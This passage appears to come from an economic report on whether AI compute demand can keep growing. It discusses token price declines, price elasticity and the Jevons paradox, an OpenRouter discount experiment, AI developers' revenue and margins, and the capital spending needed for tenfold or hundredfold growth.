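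The result is strongest for tasks with answers that a computer can check, mostly in software. Much office work can't be checked this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies are unlikely to let agents do this kind of work unsupervised until they can trust the agents' judgement or check the results cheaply.

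A 50% success rate is also too low for most unattended work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from METR's data, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Companies' own work is messier than a test, with unclear goals and information scattered among many people.

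Errors in METR's measurements matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that uncertainty about how long people take on each task could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

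Naam found a much larger gap, but at the same doubling rate it amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. If the gap stays constant, agents could still become reliable enough for long office tasks before the end of 2029. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, people will have to keep checking agents often, and each person will be able to run only a few at a time.

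## How demand responds when tokens get cheaper

The saturation and spread scenarios both assume that the compute needed per token halves by 2029, and they set the amount of work people give to agents separately. But the two are connected, because a token that takes less compute costs less to produce, so sellers can cut its price, and customers then use more tokens. If efficiency improves tenfold, customers need half as much compute as before if they use five times as many tokens, and twice as much if they use twenty times as many. The outcome depends on price elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price.

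### Three prices

People who say tokens are getting cheaper may mean the price of tokens from a particular model, the price of a fixed level of ability, or the price of the best available model. These prices have behaved very differently.

A model's price rarely changes after launch. Zhang and colleagues tracked the models sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that the list prices of closed models changed in only 4.8% of months. A price index that follows each model from one week to the next fell 14% a year. When they gave popular models more weight, the index rose about 11% a year, mainly because Google and DeepSeek had launched two heavily used models at promotional prices and later raised those prices.

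New models keep matching the abilities of older ones at much lower prices. Epoch AI took scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks over three years and measured how quickly the price of matching them fell. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and was 40-fold for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. In a Sequoia Capital interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put the fall at about 60-fold a year for models of equivalent quality.

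Estimates of how fast prices have fallen differ even for a single level of ability. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price of a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or about 32-fold a year. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, describes a fall of just over 40-fold in the two years to early 2025, or about sixfold a year.

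Zhang and colleagues found that prices fell much more slowly. They compared weekly list prices while holding constant the models' ability, speed, context window and some other features, and again gave popular models more weight. The price fell 71% a year, or by a factor of about 3.4. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the mid-range tier.

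| Price | Source | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model, all models counted equally | Zhang and colleagues | 14% fall |
| A particular model, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | 11% rise |
| Economy tier | Du | 47% fall |
| Mid-range tier | Du | 36% fall |
| Fixed ability, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | 71% fall (3.4-fold) |
| Fixed ability, GPT-4's science score | Epoch AI | 40-fold fall |
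| Fixed ability, "equivalent quality" | Patel | about 60-fold fall |

Much of the gap between 3.4-fold and 40-fold probably comes from the choice of models. The steepest estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, even if few people use it. A small new model may also match an old one on a test without being as good at other work. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls in its data were recent and may not continue. The slower rate is safer for a chip forecast, because chips have to run the models that customers choose.

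The best models have sometimes become more expensive. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. The price of Google's flagship Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Tunguz estimates that the premium tier cost 13 times as much as the cheapest tier for about a fifth more measured ability.

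Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant through 2025, while the models people used got much better. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price fell 17% a year over a longer period, far more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability. Customers took most of the improvement as better models rather than lower prices.

A price per token can also mislead when a new model writes more tokens for the same task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, and cites reports that testing the best models can cost thousands of dollars. New and difficult tasks are expensive because models have to reason at length. Epoch AI argues in a separate article that this expense is temporary because the price of reaching any given level of ability soon drops.

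### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned far more coal after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task. Steam power had become cheaper, and people found so many more uses for it that the added demand outweighed the coal saved per task. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If it holds for AI, reducing the compute needed per token will increase total demand for compute.

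The size of the effect follows from three quantities. Suppose the compute needed per token falls by a factor of g, sellers cut the price by the same factor, and customers' elasticity is ε at every price. Then:

- new price = old price ÷ g
- new number of tokens = old number × g^ε
- new compute = (old compute per token ÷ g) × (old number of tokens × g^ε) = old compute × g^(ε−1)

The exponent is positive if ε is above 1, so efficiency then raises the demand for compute. If ε is below 1, efficiency reduces it. For a hundredfold improvement in efficiency, the results are:

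| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10x | 0.1x |
| 1 | 100x | 1x |
| 1.5 | 1,000x | 10x |
| 2 | 10,000x | 100x |

Customers buy more tokens in every row, so a rise in token use after a price cut is not evidence of a Jevons paradox. SemiAnalysis has defended building data centres by arguing that cheaper tokens increase demand. Demand for tokens does rise at any elasticity above zero, but demand for compute rises only if elasticity is above 1.

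Spending, the price times the number of tokens, also changes by a factor of g^(ε−1). Demirer and colleagues show that in a competitive market where the price equals the cost of production, lower costs raise total spending only if the elasticity exceeds 1. So for efficiency alone to raise demand for compute to ten times today's level, customers have to spend ten times as much on tokens.

### What the formula assumes

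The formula treats elasticity as constant, which is unlikely over a hundredfold change in price. If elasticity is 1.5 for the first tenfold fall in price and 0.5 for the next, compute demand rises 3.2-fold and then returns to its starting level. Xing expects elasticity to decline over time. He argues that developers who are experimenting respond strongly to prices, chatbot users respond moderately, companies that have built AI into their software respond little, and robots and self-driving cars would respond least. As the last two groups grow, the whole market would become less sensitive to price. This is plausible, but Xing doesn't estimate any of these elasticities.

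Elasticity could also rise for a while, because some uses, like the law firm's check of its old contracts, make sense only below a certain price. When the price falls through the range where a large new use becomes worthwhile, demand can jump and then respond much less to further cuts.

The formula also assumes that sellers pass on the whole efficiency gain. If they keep some of it as profit, the price falls by less than g while compute per token still falls by g. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold but the price falls only 3.2-fold, half the improvement in logarithmic terms. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 5.6 times as many tokens, and the compute needed falls by 44%. With this degree of pass-through, the elasticity must exceed 2 for efficiency gains to raise compute demand.

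Sellers seem able to keep part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues studied 43 downloadable models, each sold by its developer and at least two other companies. For the median model, the developer charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest company running it. Customers who subscribe for a fixed monthly fee don't pay per token, so a price cut can affect them only through their usage limits. When OpenAI cut two of its prices in July 2026, it also adjusted those limits, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*.

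Prices can also fall when compute per token does not. A seller may accept a lower profit to win customers, or may pay less for each unit of compute because a new chip is better value. Customers still buy g^ε times as many tokens, but each token takes as much compute as before, so compute in H100e also rises by a factor of g^ε. *The Price of Progress* separates these causes by dividing the fall in the price of inference by the improvement in hardware prices, which gives an estimate of how much less calculation a given task requires.

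If hardware becomes ten times cheaper and models need a tenth as much computation per token, tokens become a hundred times cheaper. With an elasticity of 1, buyers then use a hundred times as many tokens, which requires ten times as many H100e, but their spending stays the same. A forecast in H100e would therefore show tenfold growth, while a forecast in dollars would show none.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell what caused a price cut. OpenAI said in July that it was passing on efficiency gains, some of which GPT-5.6 had helped find. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also describes pressure from cheap Chinese models, and Tunguz thought the largest cut could be an attempt to win market share. That cut lowered the price by 80%, to a fifth of its previous level. At an elasticity of 1.1, customers would buy 5.9 times as many tokens. Serving them would take about 17% more compute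 if the whole cut came from efficiency, and 5.9 times as much if it all came out of OpenAI's profit.

The formula assumes the demand curve doesn't shift, so an estimate of elasticity has to leave out growth from better models and new customers.

### Ninety per cent off

The clearest recent test of customers' response to prices is a sale on OpenRouter. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, which OpenAI launched at $30 per million output tokens for Sol, the most capable, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna, as Willison records. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter's customers got 50% off Terra and Luna. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total discounts to 60% and 90%. Sol stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the sale with use from 8 to 26 July:

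| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output price at launch, per million tokens | $6 | $15 | $30 |
| Output price from 30 July, with both discounts | $0.60 | $6 | $30 |
| Change in daily tokens | 13.8x | 5.6x | 1.1x |
| Change in spending at the final discount | 1.4x | 2.2x | 1.1x |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 | – |

The implied elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which token use rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. Luna's price fell tenfold and its token use rose 13.8-fold, so its elasticity is log 13.8 ÷ log 10, or 1.14. Terra's price fell 2.5-fold and its token use rose 5.6-fold, so its elasticity is log 5.6 ÷ log 2.5, or 1.88. If elasticity were constant, two versions of the same model sold in the same weeks should give more similar results.

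Both figures probably overstate how much the whole market would respond, since customers could switch from other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Competitors' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from other companies. If every company had cut its prices by 90%, customers would have had no reason to switch, and use of Luna would have grown much less.

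These figures are shares of a total, so they don't show that competitors sold fewer tokens. OpenRouter says that most of them sold more, although Anthropic did not. Still, there is no sign that the sale increased the total number of tokens on the platform. Terra and Luna's share rose about 11-fold and their tokens by at most 13.8-fold, so the total can have grown by only about a quarter between the two periods. OpenRouter's traffic grew eightfold in the six months to late November. At that rate, it would grow by roughly a quarter in the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods. The total therefore grew about as fast as one would expect without a sale, although the rounded shares leave room for some new demand.

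The launch date also weakens the comparison. OpenAI launched all three models on 9 July, so the earlier period covers their first weeks, when customers were still trying them out. Sol's small increase suggests this had little effect, but customers may adopt a cheap model more slowly than a flagship.

Use after the sale is harder to explain by price alone. On 15 August OpenRouter's discount ended and the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, although OpenAI's own cuts remained. With an elasticity of 1.1, use should have fallen by more than half. Instead, daily use over the next six days averaged 38% more than during the sale. Only 32% of the 100,000 or more customers who had used the models were still using them, so those who stayed must have been unusually large customers.

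Large customers may need time to test a model and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the response to a change on OpenRouter arrives within three weeks. A 19-day sale could therefore miss most of the switching that a lasting price cut would cause. It would also miss new products that companies build because tokens are cheaper, which are the main reason to expect higher long-run elasticity.

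### Estimates from everyday prices

Demirer and colleagues used smaller price differences. Several companies often sell the same downloadable model on OpenRouter at different prices, so differences in ability can't explain why customers choose one seller over another. They analysed 32,539 observations, each covering one seller and one model on one day. They estimated an elasticity of 0.55 when they ignored differences between models, and 1.11 (standard error 0.22) when they compared sellers of the same model on the same day and allowed for each seller's usual popularity.

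An elasticity of 1.11 is low for identical products. If one petrol station on a street cut its price by 10%, it would probably sell much more than 11% more petrol. Some of the response on OpenRouter may not come from customers, because the platform automatically sends many requests to cheaper sellers. When all prices fall together, customers have no reason to switch sellers, so their response should be smaller still. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave open a larger response over several years, because companies take time to decide how much to use AI.

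Zhang and colleagues estimated how customers choose among models. Their main estimate of the elasticity is about 0.7. To get it, they used DeepSeek's release of V3 and R1 around January 2025 as an instrument, a source of price differences that should be unrelated to the models' unmeasured quality. DeepSeek charged about a tenth of competitors' prices, which changed how expensive each existing model looked in comparison.

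Zhang and colleagues show that their instrument didn't work as intended. Competitors barely changed their prices in response to DeepSeek, and applying the same method to 26 different eight-week periods, most of which had nothing to do with DeepSeek's release, gave them much the same estimate. The 0.7 therefore describes the ordinary pattern that, among models of similar measured ability, the expensive ones sell fewer tokens. If those models are expensive because they are better in ways the benchmarks miss, customers are more sensitive to price than the estimate suggests.

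They then tried other methods:

| Method | Price coefficient |
|---|---|
| Comparison of models at different prices | 0.69 |
| Changes in a closed model's own price | 0.87 (95% range 0.36–1.49) |
| Profit margins | 1.39–1.87 |
| Relation between models' prices and ability | 1.62–2.05 |

The price coefficient is nearly the same as the elasticity for a model with a small market share. The estimates from profit margins assume that sellers maximise profit. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price and selling fewer tokens, so a profit-maximising seller must face an elasticity above 1, and its margin indicates how far above. But AI developers may be keeping prices low to gain customers, and Zhang and colleagues had to infer the margins from downloadable models because closed developers don't publish theirs.

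All four methods measure how customers divide their tokens among models. Total demand also depends on whether customers send longer or more complicated requests when tokens get cheaper. Zhang and colleagues tested this. In two versions of their analysis, a 1% lower price went with about 0.1% more tokens per request, but in a third it went with 0.2% fewer. More capable models attract more complicated work, which hides any effect of the price. Zhang and colleagues assumed no effect in the rest of the paper.

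### Spending totals

Evidence on the whole market comes from total spending and use, which imply much higher elasticities. Rogelberg reports that the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023, and the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index shows spending on language models doubling between late 2025 and June 2026. Torsten Slok of Apollo calls this "Jevons paradox in action". These two changes cover different periods, so we can't calculate an elasticity from them.

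Bain's 2025 figures for price and use cover the same period. If the halving in price had caused all of the 5.5-fold growth in use, the elasticity would be log 5.5 ÷ log 2, or about 2.5. The same calculation for OpenRouter between January and November 2026, when paid tokens rose 52-fold and spending rose 8.4-fold, gives about 2.2.

Neither figure is a good estimate of elasticity, because better models and new customers also increased use. If elasticity is 1, halving the price doubled use in Bain's data and other changes multiplied it by another 2.75. If it is 0.5, the other changes multiplied use by 3.9. The totals fit either explanation equally well. Bain's analysts attribute much of the increase to companies upgrading to newer models and to agents using more tokens per request, and both could have happened without a fall in prices.

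The evidence for a Jevons paradox is therefore weaker than the growth in spending suggests. The best short-run estimates are close to 1 and include switching, so the short-run elasticity of the whole market is probably below 1. The long-run elasticity could be well above 1 if cheap tokens lead companies to automate tasks they would not have considered automating before, but nobody has measured it.

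Small differences around 1 have large effects once the efficiency gains build up. This table applies the formula over three years, using the slowest and one of the faster rates for a fixed level of ability and assuming that the whole price fall comes from lower compute per token:

| Elasticity | Compute needed if tokens get 3.4 times cheaper a year | Compute needed if tokens get 40 times cheaper a year |
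|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5x | 0.1x |
| 1 | 1x | 1x |
| 1.2 | 2x | 9x |
| 1.5 | 6x | 250x |

The last column is unrealistic because many customers don't keep buying the same level of ability as it gets cheaper. They move to a better model that needs more compute per token. The 3.4-fold rate is also too high for the average token for the same reason. A forecaster can get almost any demand figure by multiplying the steepest published price fall by an elasticity above 1, but the calculation applies only to a market where everyone still uses the equivalent of GPT-4.

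Tunguz argues that demand for chips can keep growing even as the best models get more expensive, because customers who can't afford them will switch to cheaper ones. But if price is roughly proportional to compute, a customer who switches from the premium tier to one at a thirteenth of the price must use 13 times as many tokens to use the same number of chips.

### The optical-fibre comparison

Telecommunications companies have already been through a large fall in the cost of a digital service. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?*, an article in a newsletter about AI investment, describes what happened but gives no sources for its figures. Between 1996 and 2001, the companies put about half a trillion dollars, largely borrowed, into optical fibre. In the same years, dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM) let them send many colours of light through one strand, which multiplied the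 capacity of fibre already in the ground by 10 to 100. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash that followed, but revenue didn't keep up with capacity, and telecommunications shares lost more than $2 trillion.

The fibre crash shows that rapid growth in use isn't enough to pay for a large investment. It doesn't by itself show that the elasticity was below 1, because companies had also built far more capacity than customers needed. Even with an elasticity above 1, an industry can lose money if it expands faster than spending grows.

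Divergent Compute proposes testing whether AI revenue grows more than tenfold when the token price falls tenfold. This is a much stricter condition than the one for a Jevons paradox. Revenue grows tenfold only if customers buy a hundred times as many tokens, which takes an elasticity of 2.

The industry could fail this test and still pay for its chips. Suppose a data centre earns $1 billion a year, new software lets it produce ten times as many tokens, and the price per token falls to a tenth. At an elasticity of 1, it sells all the extra tokens and still earns $1 billion. Revenue has to grow only if companies add hardware. If they double their equipment and equipment prices stay the same, revenue has to double, which takes an elasticity of 1.3 if nothing else increases demand. At an elasticity of 1.5, revenue would grow 3.2-fold and could support about three times as much equipment.

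AI resembles fibre in some ways. Better software raises the output of installed chips, just as DWDM did for installed fibre. doubleAI's tripling of a B200's peak output suggests the gains can be large. Companies also have to order chips and buildings well in advance, so new capacity keeps arriving after efficiency has improved. Divergent Compute adds that one hyperscaler has started renting out spare capacity.

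When tokens get cheaper, AI customers can get better answers by choosing a larger model or letting it reason for longer, whereas a bit sent through improved fibre is no more useful than before. This helps explain why the average price on OpenRouter held steady in 2025 while the price of a fixed level of ability fell sharply. This support for average prices may be weakening, since the figures for January to November 2026 imply that the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by more than 80%.

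Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than fibre, which can stay in use for decades. Large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five to six years, according to company filings that Zhang and colleagues cite. A surplus of chips would therefore shrink faster than a surplus of fibre if companies stopped buying. But chip owners have less time to earn their money back, so they can't wait ten years for demand to catch up.

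So far, AI revenue has grown as prices have fallen. Divergent Compute acknowledges that the leading developers' revenue rose severalfold as prices collapsed, and in mid-2026 Google, Amazon and Nvidia all said they had more demand than they could supply. But on OpenRouter, token use rose over a recent four-week period while spending stayed flat, which looks more like what happened with fibre. If spending stayed flat across the market while companies kept adding chips, each chip would earn less, however many tokens it produced.

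## Whether revenue and finance can carry the growth

The money for AI chips comes from customers, or from investors who expect customers to repay them. A forecast that demand will grow tenfold or a hundredfold is therefore also a forecast about revenue. AI developers' revenue has grown about as fast as that of any company of their size in history, but growth began to slow in the second half of 2026.

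### What AI developers earn

AI developers usually publish a run rate, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a similar measure. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then, according to Epoch AI, to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic (2026) gave a figure of more than $47 billion in May, when it announced a $65 billion funding round. The most recent figures for both leading developers are from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*:

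| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion | about $25 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | – |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because when a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Their combined revenue roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and multiplied by another 3.5 in the first eight months of 2026. They earn more than half of the generative AI industry's revenue, which Exponential View put at about $175 billion a year in June.

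A company can choose which weeks to scale up into a run rate, so quarterly accounts are firmer evidence. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. These figures come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*:

| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
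|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue scaled up to a year | $19 billion | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Rise since the previous quarter, scaled up to a year | – | $27 billion | $22 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase was also smaller in dollars.

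SemiAnalysis found a similar slowdown across AI developers. It estimates the increase in their annual recurring revenue at $35 billion in the second quarter and $33 billion in the third, and thinks it could fall to $20–25 billion in the fourth, 金融界 reports. Percentage growth falls faster than the dollar increases because the total is getting larger. Starting from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $55 billion at the end of March, SemiAnalysis's figures imply growth of 64% in the second quarter, 37% in the third and 16–20% in the fourth. Growth of 16–20% a quarter would still roughly double revenue in a year.

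Lower prices explain only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by at most 52% instead of 47%. These figures leave out the effect of customers switching to a smaller Claude model or to a competitor. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to sell more, since it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute during the quarter.

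Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier now pay about nine times as much. About 250 customers paid more than $10 million each over the past year. This shows that many companies find the models worth paying for, but their spending can't grow this fast for long. At that rate, a customer that spends $10 million a year now would spend $810 million a year in two years. Most companies would set limits before then, as Uber has for its programmers.

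### How much spending would have to grow

Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The hyperscalers' capex has been growing about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If both rates continue:

- growth in new compute = 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times a year
- time until new compute is ten times as large = log 10 ÷ log 2.21 = 2.9 years
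- capex at that point = $1 trillion × 1.7^2.9 = $4.7 trillion a year

For a year's new compute to grow a hundredfold takes 5.8 years, by which time capex is about $22 trillion a year. Slower growth in capex delays both dates but also makes the compute cheaper, because chips have longer to improve:

| Growth in capex per year | Years to 10x | Capex per year at 10x | Years to 100x | Capex per year at 100x |
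|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | $1 trillion | 17.6 | $1 trillion |
| 20% | 5.2 | $2.6 trillion | 10.4 | $6.6 trillion |
| 40% | 3.8 | $3.6 trillion | 7.7 | $13 trillion |
| 70% | 2.9 | $4.7 trillion | 5.8 | $22 trillion |

The results are sensitive to the 30% figure. In 2025 the hyperscalers' capex grew 70% while the world's new compute grew 2.7-fold, so a dollar of capex seems to have bought nearly 60% more compute than the year before. Hyperscalers' use of their own cheaper chips may explain some of this. If compute kept getting cheaper at that rate, tenfold growth would take 2.3 years and bring capex to $3.4 trillion a year, and hundredfold growth would bring it to about $12 trillion.

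One trillion dollars is almost 1% of world output. If world output is about $120 trillion and grows 5% a year in nominal terms, capex of $4.7 trillion would be about 3.4% of it in late 2029. That would be an extraordinary amount for one industry, but the world would have the physical resources for it. Capex of $22 trillion in 2032 would be about 14% of world output and two thirds the size of today's US economy. Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of output, so AI would take more than half of it.

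Customers would also have to pay for the equipment. Suppose companies spread the cost of each purchase over five years, in line with how large technology companies account for their servers. With capex growing 70% a year, the cost charged to any one year is about 45% of that year's capex:

| | Capex per year | Equipment cost charged to that year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 trillion | $0.45 trillion |
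| New compute at 10x | $4.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| New compute at 100x | $22 trillion | $9.8 trillion |

The generative AI industry was earning somewhat under $200 billion a year in August, less than half of the $450 billion in the first row. Many of the chips are also used for work that earns money elsewhere, such as choosing posts and advertisements, so the gap isn't necessarily a loss. But as AI spending grows, that other work can pay for a shrinking share of it. Generative AI would eventually have to earn most of the money itself, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and profit.

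The industry's revenue would have to slightly more than double every year to reach $2.1 trillion by late 2029, and nearly double every year for six years to reach $9.8 trillion by 2032. Both rates are well below recent growth. But if AI developers kept adding $20–25 billion of annual revenue each quarter, they would add $240–300 billion in three years, which is far too little. To pay for tenfold growth on this schedule, they would have to add more revenue each year than the year before.

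In the hundredfold case, customers would have to pay AI companies around 6% of world output just to cover the equipment. They could do that only if AI was doing a large share of the world's work or had made the world much richer. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the leading developers. Once those developers use most of the world's AI compute, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling capex every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

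### The case for continued growth

Dylan Patel expects revenue on this scale. He told Sequoia Capital that inference would become a much bigger market than oil and make up "many percentage points of the GDP". The argument for this view is that better models widen the range of useful tasks faster than companies can add compute. When models can do a new kind of paid work, the people who pay for it become potential customers, even if existing customers already use as much AI as they want.

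Revenue has followed this pattern twice. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, its run rate rose to $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed in 2024, when revenue tripled. You and Bye think the jump in 2026 may have a similar cause: coding agents became good enough for many programmers around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth will slow again as programmers finish adopting the agents, unless models pass another threshold, such as handling large projects or office work outside software.

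The ChatGPT precedent is fairly encouraging for the tenfold case, since even the slower growth after the first jump was threefold a year. Part of today's revenue growth would also continue without better models, because many potential customers haven't adopted the existing ones. You and Bye estimate that if OpenAI and Anthropic pass $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027 and progress then stops completely, AI will still become a trillion-dollar industry. That would cover about half of the equipment cost in the tenfold case.

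But better models don't automatically bring in more money. By METR's measurements, the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every few months through the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue gains got smaller. Patel's own company concluded in December that better models no longer reliably raise revenue. The widening range of tasks is a good reason to expect new customers eventually, but it is weak evidence that they will arrive within three years, when companies have to pay for the chips they are ordering now.

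Growth also gets harder to sustain as revenue gets larger. You and Bye point out that if the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a forecast. Either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy, and a few years of past revenue aren't enough to tell which will happen.

### Are AI developers selling below cost?

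Sceptics argue that today's revenue overstates what customers would pay, because AI developers subsidise their use. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains how subscriptions can create this subsidy. On a $20 monthly plan, a person who uses AI ten times as heavily as another subscriber costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same price. Heavy users can therefore consume more compute than they pay for, and some would use far less if they had to pay by the token.

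MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay for the tokens they use, rather than from subscriptions. The subscription plans have usage limits, which cap the losses on heavy users.

Anthropic's second quarter is stronger evidence against a general subsidy. The company made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for research, training and serving customers, which it couldn't have done if it had been selling tokens below cost overall. The third-quarter operating loss does little to weaken this evidence, because it included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion, the figure in many headlines, came mostly from an accounting charge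 on notes that can convert into shares.

The argument about thin margins is stronger. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), AI developers have a structural problem because they must spend more on compute as they win more customers. A traditional software company can serve another customer at almost no cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, close to 60% of its revenue, although some of that compute went to research.

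The additional revenue also added little profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but adjusted profit rose by only about $350 million, or roughly 6 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Anthropic says the main reason was short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It expects to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity. Margins should recover if it does and if customers keep buying enough to fill the capacity it has committed to.

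EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts those commitments at $900.9 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of expected compute payments outside the total. The contracts run for up to about two decades, but some of the leases last only five or ten years, so the payments will probably be much larger in the early years than the $50 billion a year that a trillion dollars spread evenly over twenty years would require. Anthropic's current annual revenue is already above $50 billion, but Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes from the company's filing that it has to reach hundreds of billions.

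Anthropic's accounts can't show how OpenAI is doing, and OpenAI has published much less. The Decoder reported in June that the two companies together were spending over $30 billion a year more than they took in, mostly on training. According to SaaStr, a publication about software businesses, OpenAI projected that it would spend $121 billion on compute and lose $85 billion in 2028, and would not break even until after 2030. The same account forecast that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so such projections can be far off.

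A developer can sell tokens for more than they cost to produce and still lose money because of what it spends on training. It could cut its losses by training fewer new models and using the chips to serve customers, but those customers might then leave for a competitor with better models. Training is also a large source of chip demand, so if investors stopped paying for it, the developer could become profitable while buying far fewer chips.

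### Suppliers who finance their customers

Another objection is that suppliers fund some of the demand themselves. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. When a supplier invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, the customer can place larger orders and the supplier reports higher sales. Those orders then look like independent evidence of demand, although the supplier helped to pay for them.

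Anthropic, at least, already earns more from customers than it spends on compute. In the third quarter it took in $17.0 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on compute. Not all of this revenue is secure, because some of its customers are AI start-ups that depend on investors. Supplier support matters more for future capacity, which Anthropic has ordered on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing.

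The technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) doubts that much of that future capacity will exist in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*. He cites data from the research firm Wood Mackenzie showing that only a third of the 241 gigawatts of announced US data centres were under active development. By his calculation, filling them would take more than $1 trillion of GPUs, while lenders agreed to only $178.5 billion of data-centre debt in 2025. He concludes that companies can't be building many of them.

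Zitron is right that a forecaster shouldn't count announcements as demand. But the debt total is a poor measure of how much companies could build in 2025, because the hyperscalers paid for most of their purchases with cash from their existing businesses. SemiAnalysis's count of building sites also shows that much of the construction due in 2027 is well advanced. Zitron's comparison will become more relevant as the hyperscalers run out of spare cash and have to borrow more.

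Matsuoka estimates how fast demand must grow for the industry to stay solvent. Under announced plans, he expects installed capacity to grow 2.6-fold by 2029, or about 1.4-fold a year. If each token needs 30% less data movement every year, customers must buy about twice as many tokens each year (1.4 ÷ 0.7) to keep that capacity busy. If data movement per token falls by only 15% a year, 1.6-fold growth is enough. Matsuoka adds that the prices of the best models must also hold up.

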